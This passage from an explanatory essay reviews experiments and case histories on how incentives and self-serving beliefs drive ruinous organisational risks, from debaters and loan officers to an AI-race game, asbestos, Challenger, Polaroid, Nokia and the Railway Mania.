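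Investors also differ in how much they encourage short-term decisions. In Edmans, Fang and Lewellen's study, the link between vesting and investment cuts was about six times as strong at companies where institutions such as pension funds owned relatively few shares as at companies where they owned many. Where they owned many, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. Large investors have more reason to study a company's long-run value, so a chief executive may gain little from showing them one good quarter.

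A short horizon doesn't always lead to more risk. Edmans and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Salitskiy that links vesting equity to lower risk-taking. This is plausible, because a chief executive who is about to sell shares may prefer a steady price to a gamble that could fail before the sale. Evidence that managers cut research to raise this quarter's profits therefore doesn't show that they accept tail risks. A short horizon encourages tail risks only when the risk produces income now and any loss is likely to come after the manager has sold, as with many mortgage securities before 2008.

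Longer-term pay can also help. Flammer and Bansal (2016), cited by Edmans and colleagues, studied shareholder proposals to make executives' pay depend more on long-term results. They compared companies where such proposals narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed, since the two groups should otherwise be similar, and found that the proposals improved long-run performance.

### How much incentives explain

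The New England study is the most relevant to ruinous risks because it tracks the banks into a depression and measures their losses. The vesting studies give more precise estimates, but the effects they find are small and mostly concern ordinary investment.

Even if incentives have a large effect, other causes may also contribute. Suppose that 30 of 100 banks take a dangerous risk when the law protects their managers' wealth, and 20 do when it doesn't. The protection then accounts for 10 of the 30 cases. The comparison doesn't show whether the managers of the other 20 banks underestimated the danger or had so much to gain that the prospect of also losing their own wealth didn't deter them.

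A gamble can also depend on both incentives and a mistake. Suppose the manager in the running example and his wife have $6 million each, and he thinks the chance of disaster is 5% when it is really 10%. At 5%, he gambles if he can lose less than $9 million, so he refuses while creditors can take the couple's $12 million and accepts once the law protects her half. At the true 10%, he would refuse in both cases. A researcher who sees only that he started gambling after the law changed will correctly conclude that liability mattered, but will miss that he underestimated the risk. Regulators could have prevented this gamble by restoring his liability or by correcting his estimate.

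To find out whether a change in incentives also changes beliefs, researchers have to vary people's stakes and ask them to estimate the odds, because bank records and vesting dates do not show what managers thought the odds were.

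## Experiments on incentives and beliefs

Experimenters can assign interests at random and then pay people for accurate predictions. Participants therefore don't choose their interest to fit an opinion they already hold, and they tend to earn less if they misstate what they expect. If their predictions still favour their own side, the interest has probably changed what they believe.

### Guessing a judge's award

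*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments of this kind on legal disputes. In the main design, two people read the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One plays the motorcyclist, who is suing for $100,000, and the other plays the driver. They have 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and each loses $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they fail to agree, the motorcyclist receives $30,560, the amount a real judge awarded after reading the same pages. Before bargaining, both guess the award, and they earn money or course credit if they come close.

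The motorcyclists' guesses were on average almost twice the drivers', although both sides had read the same pages and had the same reason to be accurate. This bias was also linked to failure to settle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) studied 49 pairs of business students. The motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by an average of $41,800 in the ten pairs who didn't settle, compared with $6,562 in the pairs who did.

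The researchers tested whether the gap caused the failures by asking some pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. The average gap was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Listing weaknesses may also have made people more willing to compromise, whatever they expected from the judge. In earlier work, the researchers had told people about the bias, which changed nothing. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

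The bias seems to arise while people read the case. In a 1995 version of the experiment, some bargainers learned their role before they read the case and others afterwards. Those who knew their role before reading settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

Debating competitions also assign sides at random, and the debaters are experienced and want to win. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters learned their topic and side, prepared for 15 minutes, took a survey, debated for an hour and took a second survey.

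One topic was whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement. The survey asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The question was factual, but one answer was more convenient for one side.

To encourage honest answers, the researchers offered debaters a chance of a cash prize. If a debater gave a probability *r* that a statement was true, the chance of winning was 1 − (1 − *r*)² if it was true and 1 − *r*² if it was false. A debater who thought the probability was 60% did best by saying so, which gave a 76% chance of the prize. Exaggerating to 67% lowered that chance to 75.5%.

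Before the competition, the two sides held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side thought the factual claims that favored it were more likely to be true than the other side did, by 7 percentage points. Debaters also became more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, with a gap of 6 points between the sides. That question excluded their own debate, so it didn't measure confidence in their own skill. Hearing the other side for an hour made little difference, and after the debate the gaps were 5 points for factual beliefs and 8 for confidence.

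Debaters with above-median experience had a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the others, but were no less biased about which side would win. The organisers' adjudicators, many of them former debaters, predicted the bias fairly well, so people in a profession can know about a bias and still have it.

Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce the bias. This is weaker evidence of stubborn belief than it seems, because the payment rule penalises small errors very lightly. Exaggerating from 60% to 67% costs about 25 cents, or 0.5% of a €50 prize, and the researchers paid out on only a few answers. A banker who buys a house at the wrong time loses far more. The debaters may have been sincere, but the experiment doesn't show that they would have kept their beliefs if errors had cost them a lot of money.

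#### How pay affects what people tell themselves

People may also deceive themselves in order to persuade others. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers. People became more confident about their performance on an intellectual test when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well, and they backed that confidence with bets. The researchers also raised some people's confidence independently, which made them more persuasive, so deceiving themselves could earn people money.

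Schwardmann and colleagues compare their results with those of other studies, including one by Chen and Gesche in which advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. The Canadian financial advisers likewise bought the same costly funds as their clients, but in Chen and Gesche's study the researchers decided who earned the commission.

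More money doesn't always produce more belief. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than people paid nothing, but people paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while people who lied for $1 needed to think they had told the truth. The study was small and did not reward accurate ratings, but it suggests that a very well-paid executive may have less need to believe what he says than a junior colleague.

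The effect at the debating competitions was about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies. Possible reasons are that journals prefer large effects and that laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed. The replication of the bargaining experiment fits this pattern, as knowing one's role widened the gap between the two sides' predictions by 0.39 standard deviations, down from 0.93 in the original.

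### Loan officers under different pay schemes

Bank employees are more comparable to the managers in earlier sections. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) ran an experiment that varied how Indian loan officers were paid for judging loan applications. The typical officer had ten years of banking experience. The applications were real requests from small businesses for loans of $3,000 to $10,000. The researchers already knew which borrowers had repaid, so they could pay officers according to how the loans had turned out.

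The basic scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted and 10 rupees for rejecting an application. An officer who cared only about this money would approve any loan with a better than even chance of repayment. A second scheme paid for every approval, whatever happened to the loan. A third paid more for approving good loans and penalised officers for approving bad ones. The researchers assigned schemes and files at random, so they could compare how officers judged the same loans under different pay.

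Compared with the basic scheme, paying loan officers for volume led them to approve more loans, and worse ones, and cut the lender's profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan, or about $320. Penalising bad loans made officers examine applications more carefully and raised profit per loan by up to 3.5%, with only a small fall in lending. Officers paid for volume would have earned the most by approving every application, but they still rejected some, perhaps because they cared about their reputations.

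The officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. The ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers told them that the staff running the experiment would never review the ratings. Even so, Cole and colleagues found that officers paid for volume gave ratings up to 0.3 standard deviations more favourable, whatever the quality of the loan.

Motivated belief predicts this result, but there are two other explanations. Officers may have raised a rating to match an approval they had already decided on, with no penalty for doing so. Officers paid for volume also tended to examine applications less carefully, so they may have missed warnings that would have lowered the rating. In either case, a bank that relied on these ratings could end up with loans that were worse but looked safer. Its senior managers might then sincerely believe the loans were safe, even though their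 own pay scheme had made them worse.

Banks often try to correct incentives by delaying pay. In the experiment, a three-month delay reduced the effort officers put into examining loans by 5–14%, because later rewards motivated them less. But the delay also reduced the harm from paying for volume, so it is most useful when the underlying scheme is bad. In another variation, the researchers gave officers 200 rupees that they could lose by approving bad loans. The officers became more careful, but the loans they approved were only moderately more profitable.

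Officers who were more optimistic, overconfident or averse to risk did not respond differently to the pay schemes. That makes it less likely that pay affects only people who are already inclined to take risks.

### Overconfidence without a conflict of interest

People can also make costly mistakes when they decide for themselves. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Camerer and Lovallo had groups of players decide whether to enter a market where only a limited number of firms could succeed. The successful entrants shared $50, and each of the other entrants lost $10. If ten players entered a market with room for four, the four would gain a total of $50 and the other six would lose a total of $60, so the group would lose $10 overall.

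Chance decided which entrants succeeded in some rounds, and their scores on puzzles or a quiz decided it in others. More players entered when success depended on skill, and the group earned less. Entry was especially high when the researchers had recruited people by telling them that skill at the quiz would matter. These players seemed to forget that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason.

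The players also predicted fairly accurately how many others would enter. They expected competition but thought they would beat it. This is a belief error without an agency problem, because nobody was deciding on behalf of a lender or a shareholder. It also fits the earlier argument that the people who choose to take a risk tend to be those who are optimistic about it.

However, Moore and Cain later found that too many players entered when a test was easy and too few when it was hard, because players focused on their own performance and neglected that the test was equally easy or hard for everyone. A firm may therefore overestimate its chances in a business it finds easy and underestimate them in one it finds hard.

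### Groupthink in the laboratory

Bénabou borrowed the word "groupthink" from Janis, who argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. They suppress their doubts, take silence for consent and put pressure on dissenters. Janis thought this was more likely if the group was isolated and under stress, and if its leader made his preference clear. His examples included the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

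Janis's theory of groupthink attributes bad decisions to social pressure and doesn't require anyone to profit from them. But he chose cases that had ended badly and then looked for groupthink in them. Close-knit groups also make good decisions, so these cases alone can't show that closeness caused the bad ones.

Flowers (1977) tested Janis's theory of groupthink by giving small teams a problem to solve. Some leaders stated their preferred solution early and discouraged discussion, while others invited ideas. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Teams whose members knew and liked one another did not clearly differ from other teams, although Janis had considered closeness the main cause of groupthink.

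A 1994 meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies, by Mullen and colleagues found that groups whose members were close because they liked one another tended to make worse decisions, especially if the group was large. Groups united by commitment to the task tended to make better ones. The experiments therefore support Janis's concern about domineering leaders better than his theory as a whole. They also rarely test whether members changed their minds or merely kept quiet, which matters because anonymous voting could help only those who kept quiet.

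### Escalation of commitment

Firms often damage themselves by continuing with a bad project rather than by starting one. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive giving $10 million for research to one of a company's two divisions. He then told them how the division had done over the next five years and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision and learned that a different executive had made the first.

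Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money, compared with about $9 million from students who had inherited the same failing division. Both groups had the same information about its prospects, so responsibility for the first choice seems to explain the extra $4 million. Staw called this tendency to put more into a failing course of action "escalation of commitment" and attributed it to people's need to justify themselves.

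The students had no real money or career at stake, which makes a vested interest unlikely. But Staw measured how they split the money, not what they expected it to achieve. They may have believed that the division would recover or wanted to avoid looking foolish. Giving more money to a weak division can also be sensible if a lack of funds caused its poor results.

Real managers can have a more selfish reason to continue a failing project. Harrison and Harrell (1993) found that people were more likely to continue an unprofitable project when stopping would hurt their reputation and only they knew how badly it was going. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found that responsibility for the original decision did increase escalation, as did the time and money already spent. A firm can ask someone other than the person who approved a project to decide whether it continues. This helps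 whether the first person is deceiving himself or protecting his career.

### An AI race between online players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some ideas from race theory with real people. Participants from a recruitment website played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player could see the rival's previous choices and position.

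Players also earned points in every round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A winner or tied player then risked a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair knew which maximum applied.

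The rules make a little danger very profitable. These are a player's expected points in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At 60% or 90%, both players would do much better if they always chose Safe. But either could win outright by choosing Unsafe just once, at a risk of no more than 10%. The game therefore creates the same conflict as the race models.

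Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels.

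In the 10% version, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so they seem to have responded to a large difference in risk. But the researchers added this version later, and its players had a different make-up, with 69% from South Africa compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis accounted for such differences, the level of risk had no statistically significant effect after the first round.

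The remaining findings come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. The link with the rival's last choice was weaker in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout (*p* = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance).

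#### Does falling behind make players less careful?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is fragile. After both players chose Safe, players were more likely to choose Unsafe the further behind they were. This association was barely significant when the analysis included players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without them (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern, if anything, reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't show that one round's choice caused the next.

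The rules also allow a simpler explanation than fear of losing. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without risking one and earn 1.4 extra points a round. In a real race, an accident can destroy a company even if it is behind.

The experiment also can't show how much risk people would have taken without competition, because every player had a rival. It didn't measure mistaken beliefs either, since the players knew the odds. It supplements the race models with evidence that many people will accept a known risk in a game that rewards it, even when they bear the loss themselves.

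The experiment can't show whether executives of an AI company would take more or less risk than these players. The players were about 28 years old on average, spent about 20 minutes on the task and could earn a bonus of at most £5. They couldn't talk to their rival, agree on a rule or pay for research into the danger, and their accidents hurt nobody else. Executives have boards, lawyers, employees and reputations, which may make them more cautious. But they may also be competing for billions of dollars, and the careers that led to their positions may have rewarded boldness.

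The same problem affects the experiments with students, though to different degrees. Bank loan officers and experienced debaters also showed biases, and Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that professional negotiators and trial lawyers may be biased too. It is therefore reasonable to expect some bias among executives, but its size could be quite different.

### How much and how long interests change beliefs

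The shift in the debating study was modest. The two sides ended up 7 points apart, or about 3.5 points each if both moved equally. In the running example, a shift of 3.5 points caused by the manager's own interest would lower his estimate of the chance of disaster from 10% to 6.5%. If he owned the whole firm and had to pay for its losses, he would still refuse the gamble, since 6.5% is above the 4.5% limit. But if he receives 5% of any profit and would lose $6 million in a disaster, he accepts at any estimate below about 7.1%, so the shift would change his decision from refusing to accepting.

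In this case, the decision-maker's pay made the gamble more attractive and also made it look safer. Neither effect alone would have led him to take it. A study that attributes part of his decision to incentives and the rest to belief would wrongly treat the two as independent, because his incentives caused part of his mistaken belief. Changing his pay might correct both, but only if his belief changes along with his incentives.

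Most of the experiments can't show whether a biased belief outlasts the incentive that produced it, because they measured beliefs within a single session. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that people's views of a fair outcome were more biased before they bargained than afterwards, which suggests that some of these effects fade quickly. The debaters' beliefs lasted longer. At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the same facts again on the second day, and the gap between the two sides' beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates. By then the debaters had taken part in at least one unrelated debate and no longer had any reason to defend their old side.

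Evidence over longer periods comes from outside the laboratory and is harder to interpret. Di Tella and colleagues (2007) studied squatters in Argentina, some of whom had received legal ownership of their land for reasons that had little to do with their views. In a survey years later, the owners held more favourable beliefs about free markets than their neighbours without titles. However, they still owned the land, so they may have kept these beliefs only because they still had the same interest.

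## Case histories from company archives and interviews

Letters, minutes and test reports can sometimes show what a company's executives knew when they made a ruinous decision, because people wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. Experiments can show that an interest shifts beliefs, but not what particular executives knew. The documents may also show who received a warning and who didn't. Interviews add things that nobody wrote down, such as which managers were afraid of their bosses.

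Hindsight makes this evidence hard to interpret. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Compared with people who weren't told how the war ended, those who were told judged the actual outcome more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Historians of a failed company and former managers who talk about it after losing their jobs have the same difficulty.

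Historians also tend to study disasters. Suppose that engineers at 100 companies write alarmed memos in the same year, and five of the alarms turn out to be right. Someone who reads only the files of the five companies that failed will find a clear warning in each and may conclude that the managers ignored an obvious danger. But a manager who received such a memo had only a 5% chance of facing a real danger. A 5% chance would still be enough reason to reject the gamble in the running example, so managers can't excuse themselves just by saying that most warnings are false.

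The camera company Kodak saw the threat from digital photography and responded to it, but still filed for bankruptcy in 2012. It is often cited as a firm that ignored the technology, but Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, found little inertia in its internal documents and other records from the half-century before the bankruptcy. Kodak spent heavily on research, sold several digital products, bought companies with promising technologies and from the 1980s ran separate units for digital work.

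Case histories drawn from archives also depend on which documents become public. Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) notes that the most important papers on asbestos surfaced in 1978, before American courts routinely sealed documents. Other companies may have known as much about their products without the public finding out.

### Johns-Manville and asbestos

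Johns-Manville was the leading American maker of asbestos products. Breathing asbestos dust causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and cancer, usually decades later. From the 1930s the company kept selling asbestos while saying little about the danger to its workers and customers.

The asbestos industry later said it had not fully understood the hazard until 1964. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), internal papers show that American companies knew of it by 1932, by which time British researchers had documented it, and that Johns-Manville settled 11 workers' compensation cases out of court during the 1930s. In September 1935 the editor of the trade journal *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to publish an article on the hazards. Simpson wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer, Vandiver Brown, that "the less said about asbestos,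 the better off we are", and Brown agreed.

In 1978, a judge ordered a new trial after reading these papers, according to a report reproduced by Common Dreams (2024). He found that the two companies had exercised "an editorial prerogative" over research they paid for, and that the industry had consciously tried to play down the danger for fear of lawsuits.

In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a company doctor in Canada, reported on the X-rays of 708 men. Seven had early asbestosis but were not yet disabled. Smith advised against telling them, so that they could "live and work in peace" and the company could benefit from their experience.

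Some of the most damning evidence is less reliable than the documents. In 1984 Charles Roemer, a former lawyer for another asbestos company, described a meeting with Johns-Manville's leaders about forty years earlier. He said he had asked whether they would let sick employees work until they dropped dead, and one of them had replied that it saved a lot of money. His account fits the documents, but his memory of the exact words isn't reliable after so long.

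Johns-Manville argued in its defence that others had known too. In July 1983 the Manville Corporation (1983), as the company was then called, announced that declassified documents showed the US Navy had known of dangerous asbestos exposures during the Second World War and allowed them. If so, the Navy shares the blame, but that doesn't mean the company was ignorant.

#### Whether the company knew it was damaging itself

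The documents show that executives knew asbestos was harming workers, but it is less clear that they knew they were endangering the company. In 1973 a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn insulation workers, and thousands of other people then sued. Columbia Business School's *How did Johns Manville's asbestos woes give birth to a turnaround?* reports that the company faced nearly 10,000 suits by the early 1980s. Juries were awarding large punitive damages, which insurance did not cover. The company filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, while still profitable, because it expected many more claims.

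Johns-Manville's earlier secrecy probably made the damages larger. According to *Gold v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp* (Ackerman, 1982), a federal court opinion from the month before the bankruptcy, the plaintiffs intended to use Simpson's papers to prove their claims for punitive damages. If the company had warned its workers in the 1930s, it would still have faced compensation claims, but it would have been much harder to portray as a deliberate wrongdoer.

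An executive in 1935 could hardly have foreseen the law of 1973, and he would have retired long before the bankruptcy. Even an owner who planned to keep the company for life might have ignored such a distant loss. If money earns 5% a year, losing a dollar in 47 years is equivalent to losing 10 cents today. By the 1960s, however, executives were much closer to the lawsuits and had more evidence of the harm.

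Vested interest fits this case best, but the main conflict was between workers on one side and managers and shareholders on the other. For decades, secrecy protected managers and shareholders while workers suffered the harm. Those who held shares when the company went bankrupt also lost money, because the bankruptcy plan gave most of the company's shares to a trust for victims. The company recovered, and Berkshire Hathaway eventually bought it.

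### The Challenger launch

NASA launched the space shuttle with two rocket boosters made by a contractor, Morton Thiokol. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster. According to a study guide by SuperSummary, more than 30 people in three places held a telephone conference on the evening of January 27, 1986, about the next day's launch. Freezing weather was forecast, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rings would not seal properly. They advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest ring temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to discuss it and reversed the recommendation. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. A joint leaked hot gas, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds, killing its crew of seven.

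The presidential Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, against their engineers' views. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first accepted something like this account. She had been looking for an organisation that had broken rules, and she told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers".

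The documents Vaughan (1996) studied for *The Challenger Launch Decision* led her to a different explanation of the launch. She went through 122,000 pages of NASA records, the Commission's 160 interviews and many interviews of her own. She closely examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that in each case people had followed NASA's rules. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she gives the example of waivers, which were a formal NASA procedure but which Commission members had taken to mean that NASA recklessly set requirements aside.

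#### How the danger came to look normal

Vaughan called the process she found the normalization of deviance. It worked roughly like this:

1. After an early flight, engineers found that hot gas had damaged an O-ring, which the design did not allow for.
2. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk.
3. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement.
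4. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

This process can happen without anyone breaking a rule or intending harm. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes it as a slow drift away from safety in which each lapse makes the next one easier. Vaughan also found that groups within NASA did not share what they knew, and that people played down or explained away unwanted test results.

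The shuttle's safe record before the Challenger disaster was less reassuring than it looked. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely.

NASA and Thiokol already had the evidence they needed to doubt their belief. During the telephone conference, people compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. These included one at 53°F and one at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. When the Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage, it found that all four flights with rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones would be about 1 in 300.

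#### The case for schedule pressure

People who blame schedule pressure can point to what happened that evening. NASA was trying to fly far more often and aimed for 24 flights a year by 1990. Lawrence Mulloy, a NASA manager, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. When Thiokol's managers met privately, one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joints could fail and kill people. He later testified that contractors normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night Thiokol had to prove it was unsafe.

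Vaughan's evidence doesn't fully settle whether the managers knew they were taking a bad risk, because managers can know this and still follow every procedure, and careful ones would make sure the paperwork was in order. But it is hard to see what they could have gained from knowingly taking a serious risk of an explosion. A mortgage trader could hope to collect several bonuses before any loss appeared, whereas Mulloy and his colleagues would know the outcome within minutes, in front of a television audience. They had also postponed this launch several times already. Another postponement would have been embarrassing, but the accident grounded the shuttle for 32 months. They had reason to take a small risk to keep to the schedule, so they probably thought the risk was small.

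In Vaughan's account, pressure from tight budgets and schedules had for years influenced what NASA's engineers and managers considered acceptable, so by 1986 nobody had to order them to ignore a danger. Shared belief therefore fits the launch decision best, but pressure helped to produce that belief.

### Polaroid and the digital camera

Polaroid made cameras that printed a photograph within about a minute. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses company records and interviews to study how Polaroid responded to digital photography. Digital imaging took up 42% of the company's research budget by 1989, and by 1992 it had a prototype camera with a sharper image than most competitors'. But it did not sell a digital camera until 1996, when dozens of other companies were already in the market.

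Tripsas and Gavetti attribute the delay to a belief about where profits come from. Polaroid had sold cameras cheaply for decades and made its money on film, which customers had to keep buying. Senior managers assumed that any good business would work in the same way. A digital camera needed no film, so it seemed a poor product however good the technology. One manager who proposed a product with a gross margin of 38% recalled his superiors asking why they should want it when film earned 70%. (Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after the cost of making the product.)

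That comparison made sense only if people would otherwise have bought film, and the managers wrongly assumed they could keep that business. A digital camera that earns 38 cents of gross profit per dollar of sales reduces total gross profit if each dollar of sales displaces more than 54 cents of film sales. But if customers are going to give up film anyway and buy a rival's camera, refusing to sell them one does not protect film sales.

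There is little sign that Polaroid's leaders expected to profit while the company declined. Employees owned a large block of its shares through a plan set up in 1988, and many lost savings when the company filed for bankruptcy in 2001. But managers who had built their careers on film stood to lose status and budgets to the digital group. Many in that group came from outside the company, and the group rejected the film model. This suggests that experience shaped people's beliefs, but the newcomers also had an interest in digital cameras, so we can't tell from the disagreement whether beliefs were shared or motivated by self-interest.

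Selling digital cameras earlier may not have saved Polaroid, either. In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti says that Polaroid and Kodak faced the same problem in the 1990s. Kodak put much more effort into digital products, and it went bankrupt too. But Roy, Lampert and Stoyneva (2018), in *When dinosaurs fly*, found that some established manufacturers of CMOS sensors, the chips that capture the image in most digital cameras, managed to renew themselves. These firms had related technologies and could sell to users within their own company. Polaroid's belief may have mattered less than its lack of such advantages.

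### Nokia and the smartphone

When Apple released the iPhone in 2007, Nokia sold about four in ten of the world's mobile phones. Within six years it had agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on interviews with 76 people, including top managers, middle managers and engineers, about the years 2005 to 2010. Nokia's central decision was to keep relying on Symbian, its ageing phone software, and to spend too little on developing a replacement.

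Nokia's top managers knew that Apple was a threat. According to *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, they feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers mainly feared others inside the company. Top managers demanded faster results without fully explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers feared that their superiors would think them incompetent or replace them, so they promised too much and kept quiet about problems. Top managers then overestimated what Nokia's software could do and neglected long-term work on a better system.

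Small distortions can accumulate as a report moves up through a company. Suppose an engineer thinks new software will take 18 months, and three successive managers above him each shorten the estimate by 15% to avoid an argument. The chief executive hears 11 months and may sincerely plan around that figure, even though nobody below him told a large lie.

Nokia's case differs from groupthink because its middle managers kept quiet to protect their own positions, which is a small vested interest. The top managers who received their reports had a mistaken belief, but they were partly responsible for it, since managers who punish people for bad news should expect to hear less of it. Vuori and Huy also found that top managers interpreted what they heard in a biased way, which is closer to motivated belief.

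The interviewees already knew that Nokia had failed when they explained why. A former middle manager may prefer to say that he was too frightened to speak than to admit that he also underestimated Apple. The study would be more convincing if internal reports from 2007 showed estimates becoming more optimistic at each higher rank. Fear wasn't the only possible cause. Cai and Canales (2023) note that Nokia's organisational structure and the way top managers interpreted competition are also part of the explanation.

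A follow-up study offers some support for the role of fear. Vuori and Huy examined Nokia's transformation between 2007 and 2013 through 120 interviews, nine of them with board members. Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* reports that the board introduced new rules for discussion with top managers, asked for many alternative plans, and pushed managers to consider data that contradicted their instincts. Nokia then moved out of phones. But its leaders and circumstances also changed in those years, so better discussion may have been only one of the reasons.

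### The British Railway Mania

In the mid-1840s, British investors financed far more railways than the country could profitably use. Investment reached about £44 million in 1847, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. An index of railway shares fell by 66% between August 1845 and April 1850.

Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors could have foreseen the losses with ordinary arithmetic. In the 1830s, railway companies had employed "traffic takers" to estimate demand from existing traffic on roads and canals, and their estimates had been accurate. The same method gives a rough limit for the entire railway system:

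1. Tax records showed that stagecoaches had room for about 597 million passenger-miles in 1834. At the usual 60% occupancy, people travelled about 358 million.
2. Traffic takers in the 1830s assumed that a railway would double the amount of travel, which makes 717 million.
3. At two old pence a mile, with 240 pence to the pound, passengers would pay about £6 million a year.
4. Goods traffic earned roughly half as much as passengers, so it would add about £3 million.

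That makes £9 million. Odlyzko calculates that investors' hopes implied revenues of £30–60 million by the early 1850s. The traffic takers' own forecasts for the new lines added up to £24 million, probably because competing railways counted the same travellers. Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million.

The true figure was 60% above the £9 million, mainly because the method ignored economic growth, so an investor could have been right to distrust the method. But even the true figure was less than half the lowest amount investors seemed to expect, and Odlyzko argues that such a large discrepancy should have made them check their assumptions.

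Recent history gave railway investors in the 1840s a reason for confidence. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the railway mania of the 1830s, which was also wildly speculative but proved the sceptics wrong and made money for investors who held on. In the 1840s, influential critics such as *The Times* and *The Economist* warned mainly that paying for so much construction at once would strain the financial system, so when share prices fell during construction, investors could believe the trouble would pass once the trains were running.

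#### What the promoters left out

Some people profited from encouraging these beliefs. Railway promoters often left unavoidable costs, such as carriages, out of their main estimates. The Yarmouth and Norwich Railway, for example, had share capital of £150,000 and planned from the start to spend the further £50,000 it was allowed to borrow. It was open about this in 1842, but such details became harder to find as the boom grew. At a parliamentary hearing in 1845, an engineer whose estimate was about £6.4 million admitted that carriages and other equipment would add more than £1 million. Odlyzko calls these omissions tacit collusion, because engineers, promoters and contractors must all have known about the missing costs.

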